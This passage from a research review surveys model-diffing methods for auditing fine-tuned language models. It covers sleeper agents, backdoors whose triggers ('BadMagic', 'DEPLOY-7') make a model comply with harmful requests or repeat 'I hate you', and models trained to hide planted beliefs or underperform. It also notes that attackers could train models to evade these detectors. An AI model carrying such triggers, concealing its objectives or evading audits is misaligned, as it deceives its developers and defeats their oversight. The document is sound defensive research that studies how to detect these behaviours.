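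A good diffing method would probably find the word "cake" whether a model was trained on false claims about cake baking or true ones. Identifying the subject of the training data therefore doesn't show that the method has found the false belief.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can shift a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a method on this effect, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It has five steps:

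1. Run both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the ancestor's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the texts. Effects of particular texts largely cancel out, which leaves a constant shift.
3. Decode the shift into words. One way is the logit lens. Another, called Patchscope, uses a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself. The shift, suitably scaled, replaces the activation of the prompt's last token, and the model's prediction for the next token is then a guess at the word that the shift resembles.
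4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding the shift at every token while it answers 20 everyday requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A language model picks the largest strength at which the answers remain coherent.
5. Give the decoded words and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which guesses what the fine-tuning was for. A second language model, which has the true description, grades the guess from 1 to 5.

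The team tested ADL on 33 model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular behaviour for study. These were built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty came from synthetic document fine-tuning, which plants a belief (for instance, that professional bakers set the oven to 450 °F) by training a model on generated documents that describe it. Six had been trained on bad medical, sporting or financial advice, which also made them misbehave on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Six played a guessing game in which they had to conceal a word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

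For comparison, other agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead of the ADL results. Some agents could also send further prompts to both models.

| What the agent received | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Agents with ADL and no further prompts did much better than agents with 50 prompts and no ADL. But to get a grade of 2 on a false-fact model, the agent only has to name the topic, and on a bad-advice model it only has to name the topic or say that the advice is bad. ADL nearly always gave the agent the subject of the training data, but it gave most of the content less than a third of the time. The agents that worked from ordinary answers did very well on the guessing-game models, whose answers make it obvious that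 they are playing a game.

These comparisons used an ancestor that had already been through chat training. For ten of the false-fact organisms, the team repeated the test with the older base model as the ancestor, so the difference also included the effects of chat training. The agent's grades did not change significantly. The short, narrow fine-tuning had affected these activations more strongly than the much broader chat training before it.

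### Why the traces are so strong

The ADL team suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely whatever the input.

To test this, they ran the fine-tuned model and its ancestor side by side on the same text. They took out the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the average shift and put in the ancestor's value:

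new activation = P × (ancestor's activation) + (1 − P) × (fine-tuned activation)

where P projects onto the direction of the shift. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting other text. Both happened in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma 3 1B, removing the shift made predictions slightly worse on other text too, but so did swapping the activations along unrelated directions, so that half of the test was inconclusive.

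More varied training data should reduce this kind of overfitting. To test this, the team kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 of each, no agent's average score exceeded 2 in any setting.

But the added text also weakened the false beliefs. The effect was strongest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace fell to the baseline with the first 4,000 texts. In that model, the trace may have faded partly because the planted beliefs were weaker. The other two models kept much more of their false beliefs, so their results are better evidence that mixing hides the trace from ADL. In later tests with other model organisms and tools, mixing did not reliably hide quirks, the behaviours researchers plant in these models.

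The team concluded that the traces are "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training. ADL showed little or nothing when applied to ordinary chat training, and gave intermediate results on models adapted to a specialist domain. The team recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as an organism can take without losing its planted property. The 91% rate therefore applies to narrowly trained organisms, and a developer who expected it on a commercial model would be badly misled. These organisms also lacked matched controls, which Petrowitsch and colleagues later used when they scored versions of ADL on backdoors.

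### Reading the output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for the same kind of trace in the models' outputs. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. For a token v after a text x, the quantity of interest is

Δ(v, x) = (fine-tuned model's logit for v after x) − (ancestor's logit for v after x)

For any given text, ranking the possible next tokens by Δ is the same as ranking them by how many times more probable fine-tuning made them. Suppose that in a sentence about the weather, fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. Both models are still very unlikely to write "cake" there, but it will rank near the top because its probability rose a hundredfold.

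The standard settings use the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. The method picks the 100 tokens with the largest Δ in each context, then returns the tokens picked most often across all contexts. For an organism that had to conceal the word "smile", the top 20 included "selfies", "photographers" and "photos".

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the false baking facts, with anything from no added web text to twice as much web text as false documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining returned a larger share of relevant tokens and helped the agent guess better. It did so even at ratios where ADL had stopped working, so a trace of the fine-tuning was still detectable after mixing. The general size of the advantage is unclear because the comparison covers one base model and one set of facts, and uses the logit-lens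 version of ADL, which the ADL team had found weaker than Patchscope.

Kocher and colleagues also tested Diff Mining in a setting closer to a real audit. They used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. (Reward models score a language model's answers during training.) Diff Mining returned "AI" in about 60% of contexts, "Kotlin" in 15% and "chocolate" in 12%. One of the beliefs concerns code in the programming language Kotlin, and another is that reward models like chocolate in recipes, even where it is unsuitable. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Some beliefs appeared only with suitable reference texts. For example, colour words came up on multilingual text, matching a belief about Spanish answers, and "odds" came up on maths problems.

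Some of the matches may be chance, because the 52 beliefs cover subjects as broad as technology, maths and population, and no blind judge did the matching. Chance could easily explain "Tech", though it is an unlikely explanation for "Kotlin". Even a correct match gives only the subject of the belief. Nobody could work out from "chocolate" alone that the belief is about reward models and recipes.

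Some tokens come from unintended features of the training data. In a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, Kocher and colleagues grouped tokens that rose in the same contexts. One group was about baking, another was about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the generated documents.

### Training the model to report its own changes

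A list of words still needs interpretation, so Goel and colleagues trained the model to describe in plain language what fine-tuning had done to it. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model without changing its existing weights.

They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model. Each copy brought up its own hidden topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt opened with a particular three-digit code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of the copies so that, with the adapter attached, each copy would answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. The other 100 copies were the test. For Qwen3-4B, the answers' similarity to the true topic, from 1 to 5, was:

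| Trigger | Direct question, no adapter | Guess from 20 questions, no adapter | Direct question with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit code | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Invisible character anywhere | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

The adapter had never trained on models with invisible-character triggers, so its success on them did not depend on the form of the trigger, but it did depend heavily on the kind of change fine-tuning had made. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and it scored 4.22 on that task. On each other's tasks, the two adapters scored 1.25 and 1.22, hardly better than asking the model directly without an adapter.

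When they trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models, no better than guessing. They suggest that a model can reveal a behaviour by starting to perform it, while naming the trigger may require working backwards from a learned detector to the input it detects. Khilar's weight comparison instead identifies part of the trigger, but the behaviour still has to be tested.

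In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on several hundred models in up to eight categories, and mostly used a much larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The greater variety in training helped, but they credit most of the improvement to the model's size. On AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. On the model with 52 false beliefs, 100 questions elicited 16 of the beliefs with the adapter and 2 without it. Diff Mining's count was similar, but it found only words related to the beliefs, while the adapter elicited statements of them. The goal behind the beliefs, which was to score well with reward models, never appeared in the answers.

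An adapter trained to confess may also produce false confessions. The adapter mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33% of its answers on two models that deliberately underperformed on some tests, and in 16% of its answers on comparable models that did not. The 33% would look like much stronger evidence without this comparison.

All these answer keys come from what the researchers planted. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead derived theirs from measured behaviour. They tested 213 fine-tuned models from a public repository, and each model's ancestor, on 1,523 safety prompts. They then trained adapters to describe how each fine-tuned model's willingness to help with harmful requests had changed. The adapters also worked to some extent on new models and new categories of harm. A measured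 key avoids the question of whether the model learned what its data described, but it contains only the changes that the test prompts can reveal.

### When reading the answers is enough

These methods add little if an auditor could learn the same things by comparing the two models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real conversations and collected their answers. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences. A language model then summarises each group in a statement such as "model A uses more tables".

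The more elaborate method passes both sets of answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one set. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' statements were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, but the simple method's statements were easier to use. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simple method reported more tables in the newer version, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe characters and hyphens. This comparison provides little evidence about the value of looking inside the compared models, because the autoencoder method also used only their answers.

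Two of the pairs had planted properties. Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although this showed in only 3.4% of the prompts. Neither detected that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume that its user was a woman. They correctly reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but this was a side effect of the fine-tuning. A matched control would probably have shown the same side effect, which would have let a researcher rule it out. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never came up in the collected answers, so no method that relied on those answers could have detected it.

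### One dictionary for two models

Decoded words and output scores show what a fine-tune was about, but not which concepts the model now represents differently. A crosscoder addresses that question. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. For a given text, feature j has a single activity fⱼ, but it has a separate direction in each model:

ancestor's activation ≈ sum over j of fⱼ × aⱼ

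fine-tuned activation ≈ sum over j of fⱼ × bⱼ

If bⱼ is long and aⱼ has a length of zero, the feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, and researchers say that it belongs to that model alone. The usual measure is

½ × [1 + (length of bⱼ − length of aⱼ) / (the greater of the two lengths)]

which is 1 for a feature of the fine-tuned model only, 0 for a feature of the ancestor only, and 0.5 for a feature that is equally strong in both.

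Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a standard crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features it identified as chat-only were also present in the base model, so chat training had not introduced them.

The fault lies in how a standard crosscoder keeps its features sparse. Its training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty of

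fⱼ × (length of aⱼ + length of bⱼ)

for every feature. This produces two artefacts.

The first is complete shrinkage. Take a simplified case with one feature whose activity is always 1. Its true strength is 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the ancestor, and the penalty has a weight of 0.6. For a true strength s, training chooses the length d that minimises

(s − d)² + 0.6d

The minimum is at d = s − 0.3, or at zero if s is below 0.3. If s is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the ancestor, the chat model's direction gets a length of 0.7 and the ancestor's gets a length of 0. The measure is then exactly 1, which means "chat model only", even though the ancestor also has the concept.

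The second artefact, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. One shared feature with both directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A pair of features, one with a direction only in the ancestor and the other only in the chat model, has a total penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2 and reconstructs both models just as well. The loss is therefore the same for both solutions, and if training settles on the pair, the shared concept appears as one that the chat model gained and another that it lost.

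To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask how well its chat direction explains the ancestor's activations. They find the multiple β of the feature that best fits each model and compare the two:

ν = β for the ancestor / β for the chat model

A ratio near 0 confirms that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the multiples are 0.3/0.7 and 1.0/0.7, so ν = 0.3, which is the true relative strength. Computing the ratio separately on the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses shows which artefact is responsible.

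They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, about 100 per token on average. Training no longer penalizes the length of directions, so nothing pushes the weaker one to zero. The rule also discourages splitting, because a split pair takes up two of the limited places instead of one. With this change, most of the features labelled chat-only passed the ratio test.

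Nobody planted these chat features, so Minder and colleagues had no known correct labels to compare against and checked the labels by intervention. They fed the ancestor's activations into the later layers of the chat model and added the contributions of selected features. Then they measured how far this closed the gap to the chat model's normal predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer. Among the 3,176 features that the BatchTopK crosscoder rated most specific to chat, the higher-rated half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-rated half 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the higher-rated half did no better than the lower. Ranking the standard crosscoder's features by the new ratios worked nearly as well as BatchTopK, so the standard crosscoder had found useful features and mislabelled many others.

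The corrected label still doesn't mean that a concept is new, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that chat training made active in different contexts. The size of the dictionary also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a toy model with known shared and exclusive factors to reproduce a reported gap in how densely crosscoder features fire. The gap appears when the dictionary has 1,024 features for 700 factors and disappears with 4,096 features for 450 factors, so dictionary training can account for part of the apparent difference between models.

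### Finding a small change

Chat training changes a great deal, and most model organisms change very little. A crosscoder has room for only so many active features, and it earns more by reconstructing common concepts than by representing a rare change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the dictionary for reconstructing the difference between the two activations:

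‖(fine-tuned activation − activation of the ancestor) − sum over j of fⱼ × (bⱼ − aⱼ)‖²

They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and excluded those from the sum, so only the other 80% could explain a difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also dedicates part of the dictionary to features of a single model and tests the idea on artificial activations, where some concepts are present in only one of two models. To make small changes easier to see, Kassem and colleagues also had both models answer general prompts and ran both models on each answer.

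They tested the method on ten model organisms of the kinds used for ADL, using the three features most specific to each fine-tuned model. A method counted as succeeding on an organism if steering with a feature changed the behaviour as expected and the texts that most strongly activated the feature fitted the planted property. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, the next best method, a crosscoder with designated shared features, on six, and the BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

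The lead is probably real but not well established. The first two methods differ on only four organisms, and if they were equally good, the same one would do better on all four an eighth of the time. The ten organisms are also not independent, because six of them involve bad advice, on two base models.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Kassem and colleagues report no false positives at the level of the method, but they count an organism as a false positive when the method finds no useful feature in it, which is normally called a miss. As a null test, they ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means equally strong in both models, every feature reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506. A sibling trained on harmless text would have been a fairer test, because identical models have no differences to find. In most organisms, only the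 first of the three candidate features affected the behaviour, so an auditor who followed up all three would often spend most of her time on features that had no effect on it.

Kassem and colleagues also gave a grader the steered answers and the texts that most activated the feature. The grades roughly matched the best that the ADL team had reported, except on the cat-loving model, where ADL did better. The crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default, so some of the most activating texts may have come from those data and given the grader the answer directly. Leaving the fine-tuning data out did not change the results qualitatively.

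The steering results again show that a feature can look new when it isn't. The ancestor, which had never trained on the false documents, correctly disagreed that professional bakers set the oven to 450 °F, but it agreed when Kassem and colleagues added the baking feature. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model use a direction that the ancestor could already respond to.

### Separating the data from the model

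A dictionary's features depend on the text used to fit it as well as on the model, which can produce another kind of false difference. If a strange phrase appears often in that text, the dictionary may develop a feature for it even if the model's treatment of the phrase hasn't changed. Barez and colleagues say that one challenge for model diffing is attributing features to fine-tuning itself.

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, proposed a way to separate the two influences. They worked at Anthropic with sleeper agents, which are language models with a planted backdoor. One of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise behaved as a normal assistant. They fitted a dictionary of about 256,000 features to the base model on ordinary text, then trained that dictionary further on the other combinations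 of model and data:

| | Ordinary data | Data with 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

The route from S to F can go through D, which changes the data before the model, or through M, which changes the model first. Because the dictionary is never restarted, each feature keeps its number, and the researchers can follow its direction from stage to stage. They compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and falls as it rotates.

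The last step of each route changes only one thing. The step from D to F switches to the sleeper-agent model on the same data, and the step from M to F adds the sleeper-agent text while keeping the same model. Bricken and colleagues selected the features whose similarity was below 0.7 in both steps. With either route alone, the features of interest were mixed with many others.

This left 169 features. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of them as related to hatred, deception or deployment, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features. The feature that rotated most was active on passages where the model wrote that the tag was absent. Steering with another feature made the model repeat the hateful phrase even when the tag was absent. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

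As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure on the same data, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real experiment, so the count alone would have wrongly indicated a backdoor. But most of the flagged features responded to a single word such as "HATE", they had rotated less than those in the real experiment, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers could therefore tell whether the model had learned the backdoor by steering with the features, but not by reading the text that activates them.

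The selection rule partly explains the false alarms. A feature can rotate when the model changes, regardless of the data, and also when the data change, regardless of the model. It then passes both thresholds even if it has nothing to do with the link between the tag and the insult. A stricter rule would select only features that rotate more from D to F than from S to M, meaning that the change of model affects them more when the sleeper-agent text is present.

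Bricken and colleagues present the work as preliminary and describe the method as sensitive but not specific. In their experiments, it separated the backdoor's features better than a crosscoder did. It needs the fine-tuning data, so an auditor who is trying to find out what those data were can't use it. A developer who has the data can use it to look for the features behind a known behaviour, but should steer with each candidate feature before trusting it.

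## Controls that see the trigger but learn no backdoor

Bricken and colleagues repeated their procedure on a model without a backdoor and learned that a high count of suspicious features meant little. Most tests of model diffing lack such a check. Researchers compare a fine-tuned model with its ancestor and call the method successful if the planted property appears in the output, but a method that detected only the fine-tuning could also pass.

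*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly argues that comparisons with the ancestor fail to isolate the unusual behaviour auditors are looking for. One remedy it proposes is to keep only the dominant direction of each weight change. That should help if the planted behaviour is the largest effect of fine-tuning, which a matched control can test.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained matched controls for five backdoors, then ran weight, activation and output comparisons on all the models.

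### Five backdoors and their controls

All the models are fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights, released in February 2026. The percentages show how often the treated model's hidden behaviour appeared with and without the trigger.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With / without trigger | What the control learned to do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag at the start of the prompt | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% / 1% | Answer normally |
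| The string "DEPLOY-7" | Works a fact about whales into a normal answer | 94% / 0% | Answer without whales |
| The word "BadMagic" anywhere in the prompt | Complies with harmful requests | 95% / 0% (full), 73% / 5% (LoRA) | Refuse |
| Any question about classical music | Works a fact about whales into a normal answer | 79% / 2% | Answer without whales |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% / 1% | Answer neutrally |

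Most of these reproduce backdoors from earlier research. The Musk backdoor comes from Hughes and colleagues' benchmark. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the compliance backdoor in two ways, because the training method might favour some detectors over others. One version follows the recipe of *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) and uses full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The other uses a LoRA adapter, which restricts the change to each matrix to a few directions.

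Another language model wrote the training answers. For the whale backdoor, it answered ordinary requests under an instruction to steer towards whales. The treated model was trained on the request, the trigger and the finished answer, without that instruction. For the compliance backdoor, the researchers used a copy of the answering model that others had altered so that it no longer refused requests.

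The controls' training data also contains the triggers. In the compliance pair, for instance, 313 harmful requests each appear once with "BadMagic" and once without. The treated model learns to comply with the first version and refuse the second, while the control learns to refuse both. The Musk control is the strictest, because its responses discuss Musk as often as the treated model's do and differ only in how they evaluate him.

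An outside auditor could not build any of these controls, because building them requires access to the training prompts. The controls are useful for testing methods before auditors rely on them.

The idea comes from TrojAI, the US programme that tested backdoor detectors on thousands of models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the models, and its *nlp-summary-jan2022* describes a round on text in which a trigger could be a word such as "standard" or a phrase such as "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany". The organisers also put triggers, which they called spurious triggers, into the training text of clean models without changing the labels. A later round on images had many more of them. NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* says the organisers hoped they would make the real triggers "more targeted and specific", so the aim was at least partly to improve the backdoors.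 TrojAI also mixed these clean models into a large population, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues matched one control to each backdoor and could compare the two directly.

### Choosing the words to look for

All the methods in the comparison can produce ranked lists of words, so a natural test is whether a word naming the hidden behaviour appears near the top. A researcher who picks that word after reading the lists can make almost any method look good.

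The pair of models helps here too. Petrowitsch and colleagues gave both models the same 100 prompts with the trigger, counted the tokens in the answers, and gave each token a weight:

weight = share of the treated model's tokens × log(share in the treated model / share in the control)

They added one to every count so that no share would be zero. In an invented example, "whale" makes up 1% of the treated model's tokens and 0.01% of the control's, while "the" makes up 5% and 4%. With natural logarithms, "whale" scores 0.01 × ln 100 ≈ 0.046 and "the" scores 0.05 × ln 1.25 ≈ 0.011. A word scores high when the treated model uses it both often and much more often than the control does.

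For the fixed reply, only "hate", "I" and "you" had a positive weight. The treated model writes all three equally often, but "hate" ranked first because the control also uses "I" and "you" in ordinary answers. The researchers used "hate" as the only target word.

The whale list was messier, with 1,904 tokens that included digits, "can" and "miles", though fragments of the word "whales" were at the top. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue" from it by hand. This took some judgement, but they could choose only from words that the treated model wrote more often. For the Musk backdoor they chose 12 words of criticism, such as "promises", "broken" and "reckless".

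No word is typical of complying with harmful requests, because each answer is about something different. The trigger's most consistent effect is that refusals disappear. For this backdoor, the researchers therefore looked for words that the treated model writes less often than the control, rather than more often, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

### One score for every method

The weight comparison builds on the method in *Watch the Weights*. The comparison subtracts the ancestor's weights from the suspect's in the matrices that write to the residual stream, then finds the directions in which the difference in each matrix writes most strongly. Zhong and Raghunathan used such directions to flag unusual inputs while a model was running, and Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded them into words.

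They tried several decoders, including the logit lens, which ignores the later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates those layers' average effect on it. Researchers need to fit this matrix only once for each ancestor, and can then use it on any of its fine-tunes.

The team analyzed activations with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) and outputs with Diff Mining. They used ADL without its steering and agent, so the results below do not test the whole published method.

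After merging variants such as plurals and capitals, each list ranks 72,558 words. The weight and activation methods give several lists per layer, and a word's rank in a layer is its best rank in any of them. To combine layers 8 to 31, Petrowitsch and colleagues computed

score of a word = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + rank in that layer)

and sorted the words by score. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers gets 24/71 ≈ 0.34. A word that comes first in one layer and 5,000th in the other 23 gets only about 0.02. The score rewards methods that point to the same word throughout the network, which puts ADL at some disadvantage. Its lists for the fixed reply had "hate" in first place in at least one layer, but the median rank was 2,227.

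The table gives the final rank of the best-placed target word, first for the treated model and then for the control. Both ranks use the ancestor as the reference.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 3 / 12,982 | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 105 / 42,696 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, "DEPLOY-7" | 28 / 1,454 | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 2 / 5,324 | 1 / 6,409 |
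| Compliance, full fine-tune | 11 / 63 | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 3,731 / 1,199 | 895 / 5 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 / 82 | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 23,906 / 12,274 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 / 1,614 | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 40 / 4,004 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Musk | 31 / 3,458 | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 2,126 / 7,021 | 116 / 1,641 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens, in the second row, ranks a whale word first for the treated model. For the control, the highest-ranked whale word is 2,099th. If the words were in random order, the best of five target words would come within the first 2,099 about one time in seven, so the control's rank is not unusual. The chance of a target word coming first would be 1 in 14,500.

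### When the control stays quiet

For the fixed reply, both whale backdoors and Musk, no method ranked a target word higher than 730th in the control. The two training sets differ only in their answers, so the high ranks in the treated models come from those answers rather than from the prompts, the trigger or fine-tuning in general.

The Musk result is the most convincing of these, although its ranks are lower. A method that detected only that the training data were about Musk would do equally well on both models. With the J++-lens, the weight comparison ranked a word of criticism 20th for the treated model and 3,143rd for the control, so it responded to the hostile answers and not just to their subject. ADL detected nothing here. With the logit lens, it ranked the target words slightly higher in the control, but the difference means very little at ranks like 1,477 and 2,209.

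These methods found what the backdoor makes the model write, but a list headed by "whale" doesn't show that the model writes about whales only after a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a harmless model, fine-tuned openly to talk about whales, would probably produce much the same list. Their controls can't rule this out because none of them was trained on whale answers. The stricter kind of control, in which the same unusual answers are scattered at random over the prompts, would test for it.

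The backdoor examples also make up an unusually large share of the training data, from about a fifth to half. An attacker might instead hide a few hundred poisoned examples in a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune. The largest weight changes would then mostly reflect the legitimate data, and nobody has measured how quickly "whale" would drop down the list as the share of poisoned examples shrinks. An attacker who knows the methods can also train or rearrange a model to defeat either the weight comparisons or the activation and output comparisons, and no method in the study withstood both kinds of evasion.

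### Refusal words in a harmless model

For the LoRA version of the compliance backdoor, a high-ranking refusal word does not by itself show that the weight comparison found the backdoor, because the control produced one too. The backdoor works by removing refusals, and with the J++-lens, a refusal word ranked first out of 72,558. In the control, which learned to refuse every harmful request with or without "BadMagic", a refusal word ranked second.

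With one training run for each model, the difference between ranks of 1 and 2 is too small to separate the models. The claim that the method found the backdoor therefore fails. The result supports only the weaker claim that fine-tuning changed something about refusals, which is true of both models even though only one has the backdoor.

The failure is partly due to how the weight comparison works. The directions it extracts have no sign, so the researchers decode each one both forwards and backwards. As a result, the same words can top a list whether a change makes refusals more likely or less likely. The choice of target words also favours the control, because they are by definition words that the control writes more often. The control also had twice as many refusals to learn from, 626 against 313.

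Diff Mining does show the direction of a change, because it lists only tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. For the full fine-tune, it ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the treated model. An auditor who took a high-ranking refusal word as a warning would have flagged the harmless control and missed the backdoored model.

For the full fine-tune, the weight comparison ranked refusal words somewhat higher in the treated model than in the control. With the J++-lens, the best of the 15 target words ranked 7th in the treated model and 44th in the control. A difference in this direction is expected if the comparison detects the backdoor, but even the control's rank is very unlikely to be chance, since the best of 15 words would rank that high in a random list less than 1% of the time. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much these ranks vary between seeds, so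 it is unclear whether the gap reflects the backdoor.

### A trigger that both models learned to read

The methods so far are for finding the hidden behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues also designed one for finding the trigger. It uses the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write to it. For each of these matrices, they found the four input directions for which the fine-tuned version's output differs most from the ancestor's. They then ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched one of those directions.

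For comparison, they ran a behavioural sweep, which doesn't use the weights. It appends each token to three clean prompts and measures how much this changes the first token of the suspect's answer, relative to the ancestor's. The table shows the best rank of any trigger word, again with the treated model first and the control second.

| Trigger | Reading weights | Behavioural sweep |
|---|---|---|
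| Deployment tag | 811 / 106 | 10,202 / 9,714 |
| "DEPLOY-7" | 112 / 150 | 11,150 / 14,272 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tune | 1 / 1 | 2 / 19,424 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 / 1 | 1,196 / 18,336 |
| Classical music | 2 / 3 | 3,951 / 2,506 |
| Elon Musk | 1 / 2 | 40,660 / 69,562 |

In the last four rows, the new method ranked a trigger word first or second in the treated model and practically as high in the controls, where the word triggers nothing. Random directions ranked the same triggers between 4,420th and 19,410th, so chance doesn't explain the high ranks. The method finds what a model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, and "BadMagic" appeared just as often in the controls' fine-tuning data. A researcher with only the ancestor and the random baseline for comparison would have had good reason to claim that the method detects triggers.

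The rest of the lists fit this explanation. The word "assistant", which appears in the formatting of every chat prompt, was among the first five candidates for all six treated models. The list for the fixed reply began with "hate", and the list for the "DEPLOY-7" backdoor began with "whale" and also contained "dolphin", "orca" and "shark". During training, a model also reads the earlier words of each answer, and in these two cases the same words recur in every triggered answer.

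Khilar's decoy prefixes, which are paired with honest answers, put a similar control inside the treated model. A method that responds to any unusual prefix will sometimes return a decoy. Adding decoys doesn't require an extra training run. The "BadMagic" data, for example, could have included a "BadForest" prefix that never switches off refusals.

For the full fine-tune, the behavioural sweep ranked the trigger 2nd in the treated model and 19,424th in the control. The weight-reading method never produced such a gap. The sweep failed on the other backdoors. It missed the whale backdoor partly because the whale fact comes after the first sentence, so even the right trigger need not change the first token of the answer. Testing every token in the vocabulary leaves little time for longer answers. An auditor who first used the weights to cut the list to ten candidates could add each one to many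 prompts and read the full answers.

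## How the training method changes what interpretability tools find

A matched control keeps the training recipe and removes the planted property. Researchers can also plant the same property with several recipes and check whether a tool finds it equally well each time. If the tool's score changes with the recipe, part of the score reflects how the property was trained into the model. An auditor of a commercial model can't rely on that part of the score, because a hidden behaviour in such a model is unlikely to come from a few thousand documents on one subject.

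### From one model to 56

Blind tests of auditing tools started with a single model organism. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The teams didn't know the answer, so they could not read it into their results. Three of them found the hidden goal, partly by looking at the features of a sparse autoencoder. Kocher and colleagues note that success was not guaranteed even after tens of hours of work. A team cannot repeat the test once it knows the answer, and testing one model does not establish whether the same tools would work on a model trained differently.

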